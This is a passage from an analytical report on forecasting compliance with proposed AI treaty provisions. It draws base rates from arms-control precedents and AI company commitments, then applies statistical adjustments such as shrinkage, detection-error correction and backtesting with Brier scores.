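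Counting all of the protocol's roughly 146 parties would give a compliance rate of 98% or 99%. The table counts only parties that had chemical weapons while fighting a major war against another party:

| Party | War | Used gas on the battlefield? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes |
| Britain | Second World War | No large-scale use |
| France | Second World War | No large-scale use |
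| Germany | Second World War | No large-scale use |
| Soviet Union | Second World War | No large-scale use |
| Iraq | Iran, 1980–88 | Yes |

On this count, four of six parties complied, or 67%. Germany's murder of civilians with gas in its death camps doesn't count as a violation because the protocol covers only warfare. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. If that counts as a violation, and Russia and the Soviet Union count as one party, the rate is 50%. The list leaves out Iran, which made some chemical weapons late in its war with Iraq, because its use of them is disputed. A full count would also have to include smaller powers.

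The comparison is imperfect because fear of retaliation was probably a major reason governments complied with the ban on gas. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had all reserved the right to answer gas with gas, and Italy and Iraq used it on enemies that could not easily reply in kind. Retaliation is a weaker deterrent for the release rule, since a government gains little by letting its own companies release untested models because a foreign company has done so. But a company hurrying to release a product is under less pressure than a government fighting for survival. The first difference suggests lower compliance and the second suggests higher, so 50–67% is a reasonable starting range for the release rule.

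### A duty to notify: the 1988 launch agreement

Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have had to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land.

The compliance record is excellent. No missed notice seems to be publicly known, and when Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. The Kremlin said it also warned the United States about half an hour before Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine in November 2024, although the agreement doesn't cover that type of missile.

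The compliance rate is two out of two if we count parties, but we can't calculate a rate per launch because the two governments haven't published a full list of notices to compare with their launches.

This record is weak evidence of how governments would report AI incidents. Satellites detect the heat of every large missile within moments, so a missed notice would be obvious, and the duty to give notice would score about 9 for verifiability. Governments also have little temptation to skip a notice, because they plan missile tests well ahead and have good reason to stop a rival from mistaking one for an attack. An AI accident is unplanned and embarrassing, and reporting it could reveal what a laboratory is working on. The launch agreement is better evidence that a notification channel can survive bad relations between its two parties than that governments will use one to admit mistakes.

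### An unverifiable pledge: detargeting in 1994

In January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by the end of May they would stop aiming their long-range nuclear missiles at any country on a day-to-day basis. Clinton and Jiang Zemin made a similar pledge about each other's countries in 1998.

The pledges resemble the military rule in both content and verifiability. A missile aimed at the open ocean looks like one aimed at a city, because the only difference is a setting in its computer. No inspector was allowed to see that setting, and a crew could restore the old targets within minutes. Such a pledge would get perhaps 1 point, for stating fairly clearly what it prohibits.

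There is no known violation, but that doesn't establish a compliance rate of 100%. Calculating a rate requires sorting cases into kept and broken, which nobody outside the missile forces could do. The true rate could be anything from zero to 100%, so the forecaster should write "no rate" in the table.

Even if every missile had stayed detargeted, the comparison would probably be too optimistic. Detargeting sacrificed little military advantage, since the missiles remained ready to use. Keeping humans in charge could be a serious disadvantage in a war where the side that waits for a person to decide loses. A forecast for the military rule therefore has to rest on a judgement about how tempted states would be to break it, and the forecaster should say so.

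The internal-use rule has no good match among past rules of conduct. It resembles the broad research ban in both verifiability score and subject, and a company or agency that broke one would often break the other. The 57–71% compliance rate from the Biological Weapons Convention is probably the best available starting point.

### Sixteen companies and eight promises

Companies have already made promises about deployment, which gives forecasters some evidence specific to AI. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the parameters someone would have to steal to copy a model.

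In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 indicators. For each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, they searched for public documents from the company up to the end of 2024. They scored a pair 1 if the documents showed the company had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

| Group or commitment | Average score |
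|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53% |
| OpenAI (highest) | 83% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association | 74% |
| The other ten companies | 41% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights. One passage in the paper gives the average score as 22.9%, but the company scores add up to 8 of 48 possible points, or 17%.

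Two members of the team scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. The whole team then settled the rest. If each scorer gave a 1 about as often as 1s appear in the final scores, they would have agreed on 50% by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.51, which is fairly modest for a choice between two answers. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

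### Why a kept promise can score zero

The 17% reflects what companies disclose, so it is not a compliance rate. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how gets the same 0 as a company that leaves them unprotected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that companies promised public disclosure under only one of the eight commitments and that publishing security practices could weaken security.

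If every claim that companies publish is true, then

score = share of promises kept × share of kept promises that companies disclose

Suppose companies keep 80% of their promises on each of two subjects, but disclose 90% of what they do on the first and 20% on the second. They would score 72% and 16%, although they comply equally on both.

For weight security, 8 of the 48 items have public evidence of compliance and the other 40 are unknown. The compliance rate could therefore be anything from 17% to 100%, and even the lower figure assumes that the companies' own documents are accurate.

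Arms control records are biased in the opposite direction, because secrecy makes them look better. A forecaster who put both kinds of record in one table would be comparing how each treats missing evidence.

Counting silence as failure would also make verifiability seem to predict compliance, because promises that are hard to verify are often about things companies keep secret. Using three codes (kept, broken and unknown) and reporting the range avoids this problem.

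In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord, which contains eight commitments on deceptive AI-generated election content. A second review, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), examined what the companies reported to a US senator, on the accord's website and to the Brennan Center itself. It was more lenient than the first review because it accepted the companies' claims without checking them. On average, companies addressed 66.4% of the commitments, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center's own request.

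Neither the 66.4% nor the 53% is a compliance rate. The 66.4% is the share of promises that companies talked about, and a company could talk about a promise it had broken. The two reviews also treat irrelevant promises differently. The Brennan Center marked them "not applicable", for example when a chip designer had no content to moderate. Wang and colleagues gave full marks on watermarking to companies that make no audio or images. Counting only the eight companies that do lowers the average from 92% to 84%. The Brennan Center's approach is better for a base rate, because a company can't break a promise about products it doesn't make.

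### Whether companies can stand in for states

There is a reasonable case for using companies' record of keeping their promises as the base rate. Companies build and release most of the models, so a government that signed a release rule would comply mainly by making its companies follow it. Their promises are also recent and concern AI, whereas the Geneva Protocol is a century old.

But nobody inspects companies on behalf of a rival, and they face no formal penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment. Under a treaty, governments could fine a company or forbid it to sell a product, but no one can do the same to the United States or China. Compliance rates drawn from company records could therefore be too low for firms under a binding law and too high for governments that have decided to cheat.

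Selection is a problem here too. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to the first group's existing practices. If so, the companies would have done much of what counts as compliance anyway, as with the shallow treaties that Downs and colleagues describe. None of the 16 companies is Chinese, so the record also omits one side of the most important relationship, between the US and China.

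For the public release rule, company promises are mainly useful as a warning about vague wording. For internal use, companies disclose too little to support a compliance rate. For military use, company compliance can't be used to estimate state compliance, because governments decide whether to let a machine choose targets, and company promises don't bind the military.

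## From a class to a probability

The table lists the scores and starting rates for the four kinds of provision. Where the record allows, the rates count only parties that were able and tempted to violate. Most of the ranges come from disputed cases.

| Provision | Score today | Score with mature instruments | Matched precedents | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips: declared | 8 (high) | 9 (high) | Limits on missiles and warheads | 75–88% |
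| Chips: undeclared | 4 (medium) | 5 (medium) | Secret nuclear facilities | 29–97% |
| Training cap: declared data centres | 4 (medium) | 6 (medium) | Caps on nuclear explosions and warship tonnage | 50–63% |
| Training cap: hidden sites | 2 (low) | 3 (low) | Same as undeclared chips | Same as undeclared chips |
| Research: large experiments | 4 (medium) | 6 (medium) | Same as the training cap in declared data centres | 50–63% |
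| Research: broad ban | 1 (low) | Low | Biological Weapons Convention | 57–71% |
| Deployment: public release | 6 (medium) | 6 (medium) | Geneva Protocol's ban on gas | 50–67% |
| Deployment: internal use | 2 (low) | 4 (medium) | Biological Weapons Convention | 57–71% |
| Deployment: military use | 0 (low) | 0 (low) | Detargeting pledges | No rate |

The release rule stays at 6 because better hardware wouldn't show whether a company had tested its model properly. The other mature scores are optimistic, since they assume governments would accept the instruments once engineers had built them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies the technical mechanisms for enforcing limits on AI hardware, but it likewise assesses only whether they could work and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

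All four kinds of provision cover some activity that other governments can watch and some that they can't, and the activity they can't watch always scores lower. The provisions differ in how long the evidence lasts. Hidden chips still exist a year later, so a late inspection can find them. A finished training run leaves a file that someone can copy and move, and an experiment may leave only an idea.

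The low-verifiability class has slightly higher compliance rates than most of the medium class, which is the opposite of what the method predicts. This could be because some violations went undetected, or because governments tend to sign hard-to-check promises only when they don't mind keeping them. It could also be chance, because each rate is based on so few cases.

### Small numbers of cases

All three parties under caps on nuclear explosions complied, if the Soviet Union kept to its limit. The raw compliance rate is 100%, but nobody should conclude from three cases that violation is impossible. A standard remedy is to add imaginary cases to the real ones:

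estimate = (α + k) / (α + β + n)

Here n is the number of real cases and k is the number in which the party complied. The forecaster adds α imaginary cases of compliance and β of violation. This beta-binomial formula assumes that a beta distribution describes the forecaster's beliefs about the unknown compliance rate before seeing the data, and that the party complies in each case with probability equal to that rate.

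Setting α and β to 1 gives a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any cases are counted. For the three explosion cases, the estimate is (1 + 3) / (2 + 3), or 80%. The 95% range is 40% to 99%, so three clean cases leave the rate very uncertain.

A uniform prior is rarely the best choice, because the forecaster knows something about other treaties. *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics* (Holsbø and Perduca, 2018) addresses a similar problem with crime rates in Norwegian towns. Small towns had both the highest and the lowest recorded rates, largely because a few crimes can change a small town's rate a lot. The paper moves each town's rate towards the national average, and moves small towns' rates furthest. The estimate for Havsik, which had about 1,000 inhabitants and the highest rate of violent crime, fell from 1.8% to 1.2%, while Oslo's barely changed.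 *When does poor governance presage biosecurity risk?* (2017) applies the same formula to a form of compliance, the rate at which suppliers' imports fail border inspections.

This is called shrinkage, and the formula above already does it. The estimate is a weighted average of the prior rate and the observed rate, and the prior's weight is (α + β) / (α + β + n). If the prior counts as five cases and there are three observed cases, the prior gets five eighths of the weight.

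The precedents in the table give 29 cases for a pooled rate: eight in the high class (limits on missiles and warheads), 14 in the medium class (eight under caps on explosions or tonnage and six under the ban on gas), and seven in the low class (the Biological Weapons Convention). The pool excludes nuclear safeguards because the only usable count covers states that pursued a bomb and omits those that were tempted but held back. On the more favourable reading of the disputed cases, the party complied in 21 of the 29, or 72%.

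| Class | Complied | Raw rate | Shrunk rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 of 8 | 88% | 79% |
| Medium | 9 of 14 | 64% | 68% |
| Low | 5 of 7 | 71% | 72% |

The last column shows each class's rate after moving it towards the combined rate of the other two, with a prior worth five cases. For the high class, the other two have a combined rate of 14 out of 21, or 67%, so the estimate is (3.33 + 7) / (5 + 8), or 79%. Holsbø and Perduca included each town in the average they moved it towards, and point out that this makes little difference with several hundred towns. It would make a difference with three classes.

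The size of the prior is a judgement, because three classes are too few to estimate it from. Holsbø and Perduca could estimate theirs from the differences between towns, and got 922 imaginary inhabitants. With a prior worth 20 cases instead of five, all three rates would fall between 72% and 74%, and a provision's class would hardly affect its rate. A forecaster should therefore show the result for at least two prior sizes.

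### Undetected violations

If the record shows violations in 5% of cases, and other governments detect only a quarter of all violations, the true rate is 5% / 0.25, or 20%. This assumes that nobody is falsely accused. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) gives the general formula, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect tests. In the terms used here:

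true rate = (recorded rate − false-accusation rate) / (detection rate − false-accusation rate)

The false-accusation rate is the share of compliant parties that the record wrongly lists as violators. If it is 2%, the estimated true rate in the example falls from 20% to 13%. If it is 5%, false accusations explain the whole record and the estimate is zero. The American accusations about Soviet nuclear tests show that this is a practical concern.

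The formula is useless for a clean record, because zero divided by anything is zero, but the beta-binomial approach still works. With three cases, no recorded violations and a uniform prior, the estimated compliance rate is 80% if other governments would have detected every violation, and 57% if they would have detected only a quarter. With no cases, the estimate would be 50%, so a clean record on a provision that is hard to check should hardly change the forecast.

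The detection rate is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. American nuclear regulators have enough data to estimate theirs. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) used more than 1,000 inspections to model violations that inspectors missed, and studied how detection rates varied between inspectors. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, explain that when detection rates are unknown, the true number of defects can be estimated from the counts of two independent inspectors but not from those of one.

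Suppose one intelligence agency finds eight violations, another finds six, and four are on both lists. The second agency found half of the first agency's eight, so it probably finds about half of all violations, and its six suggest a total of 12. But agencies share tips and watch the same suspects, which makes their lists overlap more than independent lists would, so the true total is probably higher.

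Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, compared Cold War intelligence estimates of nuclear programmes with what later emerged. British and American estimates were right well over 90% of the time, but since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Estimates tended to be better where international inspections were stricter. The estimates were of a programme's progress, not of treaty violations, but the findings suggest that correcting for error should usually lower the compliance rate, and lower it more where inspections are weak.

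A historical record includes any violation that has come to light by now, even if nobody noticed it at the time. Suppose 95% of violations in the high class are now known, 90% in the medium class and 70% in the low class, with no false accusations. The shrunk rates then become roughly 78%, 65% and 60%. The classes are now in the expected order, but the low class is last only because of the assumed 70%, so a forecaster shouldn't present that order as a finding from the data.

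### Uncertain classes

A declared-chips provision scores 8, the minimum for the high class, and another coder might put it in the medium class. The forecaster can weight each class's rate by the probability that the provision belongs there. In the invented example of Anna and Ben, Ben agreed with eight of Anna's ten "high" ratings and put the other two in the medium class. Using those shares as a rough guide:

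0.8 × 78% + 0.2 × 65% = 76%

A training cap in declared data centres scores 4, so the natural weights are about half medium and half low, which gives a rate of 62% or 63%. The separate class rates are still worth reporting, because the average doesn't show how much the result depends on one point in the scoring.

### Temptation

Forecasters of war have to make a similar adjustment. Rao (2026) explains in *Revenge of the Experts* that the chance of two randomly chosen countries fighting in a given year is almost zero, but analysts want to know what happens once there is a crisis. Of the international crises since 1945, 17% reached full-scale war. When leaders thought their country's existence was at stake, 69% of crises led to serious clashes or war, compared with 37% when the stakes were lower.

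With hundreds of treaty cases, a forecaster could likewise sort them by what a violator stood to gain. With 29, adjusting the odds is more practical. A compliance rate of 76% means odds of about 3.1 to 1. If breaking a chip limit seems tempting enough to double the odds of violation compared with the missile treaties, the odds of compliance fall to about 1.6 to 1, or 61%.

"Double" is a guess. Rao's two figures imply that existential stakes multiplied the odds of escalation by 3.8, and using that multiplier here would lower the compliance rate to 45%. But escalating a crisis is a different decision from secretly breaking a treaty, so the ratio is evidence only that high stakes can have large effects.

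Under Kahneman and Tversky's rule, an analyst whose past judgement justifies an r of 0.3 would move the estimate only 30% of the way from 76% to 61%, which gives 71%.

This step should adjust only for the extra temptation to cheat that an AI provision creates. The reference classes already leave out most parties with no reason to cheat, so adjusting for all of the temptation would count some of it twice. A forecaster who started from every party to the Biological Weapons Convention would need a much larger adjustment.

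### From a yearly rate to a forecast period

A compliance rate needs a period. If a party has the same chance of starting a violation each year, then

chance of compliance for T years = (1 − yearly violation rate)^T

At 3% a year, a party has a 74% chance of complying for ten years.

The yearly rate should count new violations, not years spent in violation. Under the four missile and warhead treaties, one party, Russia, began a violation in about 95 party-years at risk, so the rate is just over 1% a year and the ten-year compliance rate is 90%. Russia's violation lasted about ten of the 104 total party-years. Using 10/104 as the yearly rate would give a ten-year compliance rate of only 36%.

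The same formula can convert a rate from one period to another. The missile and warhead limits applied for 13 years on average, so the adjusted 71% for declared chips corresponds to a yearly violation rate of about 2.6%.

| Period | Chance that one party complies |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 88% |
| 10 years | 77% |
| 20 years | 59% |

The yearly risk of a violation can change over time. Undeclared stockpiles of chips, for example, are most dangerous early on, before the chips wear out. If the risk is 4% in each of the first three years and 1% in each of the next seven, the probability of compliance for all ten years is 0.96³ × 0.99⁷, or 82%.

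### From provisions to a treaty

Suppose a party has a 90% chance of keeping a chip limit, an 80% chance of keeping a training cap and a 60% chance of keeping a research ban. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it keeps all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 43%. If they aren't independent, the chance could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. It can't exceed 60% because keeping all three includes keeping the research ban. It falls to 30% if the party never breaks two provisions at once, because it then breaks exactly one in 10% + 20% + 40% = 70% of cases.

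Violations of chip limits and training caps would probably occur together. A secret run above the cap would almost always need an illegal group of chips, and few governments would risk hiding thousands of chips without planning to use them.

The forecaster can account for this by estimating the chance that a party keeps each provision, given that it keeps the earlier ones. If a party that keeps the chip limit has an 88% chance of keeping the training cap, the chance that it keeps both is 0.9 × 0.88, or 79%. Treating the two provisions as independent would give 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The 88% is consistent with the original 80% for the training cap if a party that breaks the chip limit has only an 8% chance of keeping the cap.

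Politics also links the provisions. In Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026), a steady rise in global tensions explains why the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated many arms control treaties over the past 20 years. A simple model allows for two states of the world:

| | Probability | Chip limit | Training cap | Research ban | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
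| Relations hold up | 75% | 97% | 90% | 72% | 63% |
| Relations collapse | 25% | 69% | 50% | 24% | 8% |
| Overall | | 90% | 80% | 60% | 49% |

The overall chance of keeping each provision is the same as before, but the chance of keeping all three rises from 43% to 49%. Correlation raises it by concentrating the violations in fewer scenarios. It also makes those scenarios worse, since a government that faces one violation will probably face several.

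The same calculation applies across parties. If the United States and China each have a 49% chance of complying with every provision, the chance that both do is 24% if they decide independently and at most 49% if they don't. The true figure is probably well above 24%, because each government's willingness to comply depends on whether it thinks the other is complying.

### Signed and kept

All of these figures assume that the provision is in force. The chance that a government both signs and keeps it is

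chance of signing × chance of keeping it, if signed

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes "Plan A", an American-Chinese agreement to slow AI development. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the scenario's individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening and a roughly 48% chance that it would then collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Multiplying 3–15% by the remaining 52% gives about a 2–8% chance that the agreement happens and lasts a decade without collapsing or becoming seriously impaired.

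Friedman criticises the scenario for assuming the political change that its policy depends on. That is a fair criticism of a prediction, but a negotiator deciding which inspections to ask for needs the 52%, not the 2–8%. An investor wondering whether chip sales will fall needs the combined figure. Publishing only that figure would make every provision look hopeless, because most proposed arms control agreements are never signed.

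Both chances depend on what the treaty says. Intrusive inspections may raise the chance that parties comply and lower the chance that they sign. If adding inspections raises the chance of compliance from 60% to 80% but lowers the chance of signing from 15% to 10%, the chance that parties both sign and comply falls from 9% to 8%.

### Testing the method

The natural test is to forecast past provisions as if their outcomes were unknown. In a leave-one-out test, the forecaster removes one case, calculates the class rates from the others, forecasts the removed case, and repeats this for every case.

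The Brier score measures forecast errors. It is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for compliance and 0 for violation. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the party complies and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25.

The three class rates then have to predict compliance better than a single rate from all the cases pooled together. If they don't, sorting provisions into classes is extra work that adds no information. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) uses this design for theories in general, comparing a theory's errors on data not used to fit it with those of a naive rule.

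We found no published test of this kind that sorts provisions by verifiability. Rapson and Kirton's *AI for Global Governance* comes closest. It trained a model on almost 14,000 assessments of members' compliance with G7 and G20 promises. On promises held back from training, one version of the model predicted compliance correctly 88% of the time for the G7 and 86% for the G20, compared with 67% for a simpler statistical model.

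The 67% is only slightly better than the roughly 62% that someone would get by always predicting compliance, since G7 leaders fully met 62% of their commitments. The 88% is much better, but the model used details such as the host country, economic conditions and each member's past record, not how easily others could detect a violation. Two of its variables do resemble the rubric's question about countable units, but G20 members were significantly less likely, rather than more, to keep promises that mentioned dates or sums of money. This may be because it is easier to show that someone has missed a precise target than a vague one.

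Accuracy is also a poor measure when violations are rare. *Triangulating War* (2018) makes this point about conflict, where a model can score well by predicting peace almost everywhere. Someone who predicted that no party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would build a secret facility would have been right 97% of the time but missed every party that built one.

The 29 cases behind the pooled rate are enough for a rough trial:

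| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.250 |
| Separate raw rate for each class | 0.235 |
| Shrunk class rates | 0.221 |
| One pooled rate | 0.214 |

The pooled rate gives better forecasts, and it also does better than the raw class rates (0.260 against 0.288) if every disputed case counts as a violation. On this evidence, sorting past commitments by verifiability makes the forecasts slightly worse.

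The trial is too small to settle much. Even if the true compliance rates were 85%, 70% and 55%, each class would need about ten cases for the class rates to predict as well as the pooled rate on average, because estimates from small classes are noisy. The coder who assigned the scores also knew the outcomes, which should have helped the classes but didn't.

The cases also aren't independent, because the Soviet Union or Russia appears in all three classes. *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series* (2020) notes that tests of this type assume the training and evaluation data are independent. Leaving out a whole treaty at a time would be better, but the low class has only one treaty, so removing it would leave nothing to forecast from.

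A proper test needs more provisions. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 by type of oversight. Nearly 40% had none, and the rest relied on consultation, self-reporting or independent verification. Splitting those agreements into provisions could yield several hundred cases, but someone would still have to score each one and find out whether the parties complied.

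Even in that sample, well-verified provisions might have good compliance records because so many of them date from the 1990s, an unusually friendly period. Wan and colleagues found that states concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in that decade and none in the next. The test should therefore also compare provisions signed in the same decade.

### Objections to the method

The trial supports the most basic objection, that there are too few cases for three classes. Until someone has scored perhaps a hundred provisions, a forecaster could start from the pooled rate of 72% and use the classes only to decide which way to adjust it and how wide a range to report. Using two classes instead of three would also help. The scores would still be useful for finding the weakest provision in a draft, which doesn't require a compliance rate.

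Critics could also say coders can get almost any answer by choosing the precedents. For declared chips, the rate is 62%, 69%, 75% or 88%, depending on two reasonable choices: whether to include the naval treaty and whether to count Russia as having kept to the New START warhead limit. Even official findings of violation are open to dispute. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised one American compliance report for offering little evidence. Baker calls the evidence mixed on whether a party to the 1963 test ban secretly tested a weapon in 1979.

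Forecasters can limit this freedom, but not remove it, by publishing the list of precedents before counting violations and reporting the result for every defensible list. A forecaster who relies on intuition has the same freedom, but nobody else can see how she used it.

Another argument is that temptation matters more than verifiability. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) looked at how Washington and Moscow handled compliance disputes under three treaties. It found that success often depended more on politics than on technical questions, and that the main factor was how committed the parties were to arms control as a way of protecting their security. This is good evidence about what happens after one side raises a concern, but weaker evidence about whether a party cheats in the first place, when the chance of getting caught may matter more.

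Still, the objection may well be right. The tanker rules are the only precedent here in which temptation stays roughly constant while verifiability varies, and they concern companies more than rival powers. If a larger test showed that temptation predicts violations better than verifiability does, it would make sense to sort the cases by temptation first and verifiability second. The rest of the procedure would stay the same.

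The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, makes the more fundamental criticism that treating AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and states are competing over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. This is a strong argument against a treaty that tried to count "AI", but a weaker one against a limit on chips, since computing power and factories are among the easier things to count. It is strongest against the research ban, which scores 1 partly for this reason.

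AI also changes faster than missiles did. A missile silo built in 1970 posed much the same problem for inspectors in 1990, but a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms would cut the number of chips needed for a given ability more than 200-fold in five years. Automated research could change the scores even faster. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect, and they are considerably harder to detect than human researchers. A 20-year forecast based on today's scores is therefore little more than a guess, and every score should carry a date and expire after about a year.

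### Asking experts directly

A forecaster could skip the classes and ask experts how likely a party is to comply. Experts can consider things no base rate covers, such as who runs the Chinese chip industry or how badly an American president wants a deal. They can also answer questions that have no precedent. For example, the AI Futures Project estimated how much computing power China could divert without unambiguous evidence reaching the United States, if China started a year before a deal and the United States enforced the deal competently. A reader quotes the estimate under *Additional research for Plan A* as 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval), with a median of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At the speed assumed earlier for H100s, that many chips could reach the draft treaty's threshold for banned training in about 11 minutes.

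According to the same post, team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Experts also tend to read the same reports and talk to each other, so ten similar answers may contain little more information than two.

Bollfrass's findings suggest that the choice of experts matters a great deal. American and British analysts were nearly always right about nuclear programmes, but continental European agencies got half of their estimates wrong. Analysts with satellites and informants may be good at judging whether a treaty partner is cheating now, but that doesn't mean that they, or AI researchers without such sources, can predict whether it will cheat in eight years.

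Rao argues that experts should start from base rates and then consider the details of the case, but doesn't test whether this beats expert judgement alone. Nobody can test this directly for AI treaties until one exists. Forecasters could get some evidence sooner by using both methods to predict whether smaller, near-term promises will be kept, and comparing the Brier scores. For example, they could predict whether the United States and China will open their incident channel by an agreed date.

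Until then, combining the two is reasonable. If the base-rate method gives 77% for declared chips over ten years and the median expert says 60%, an equal weighting gives about 69%. The experts should give their estimates before they see the 77%, because otherwise many will start from it and the forecaster will count the same evidence twice.
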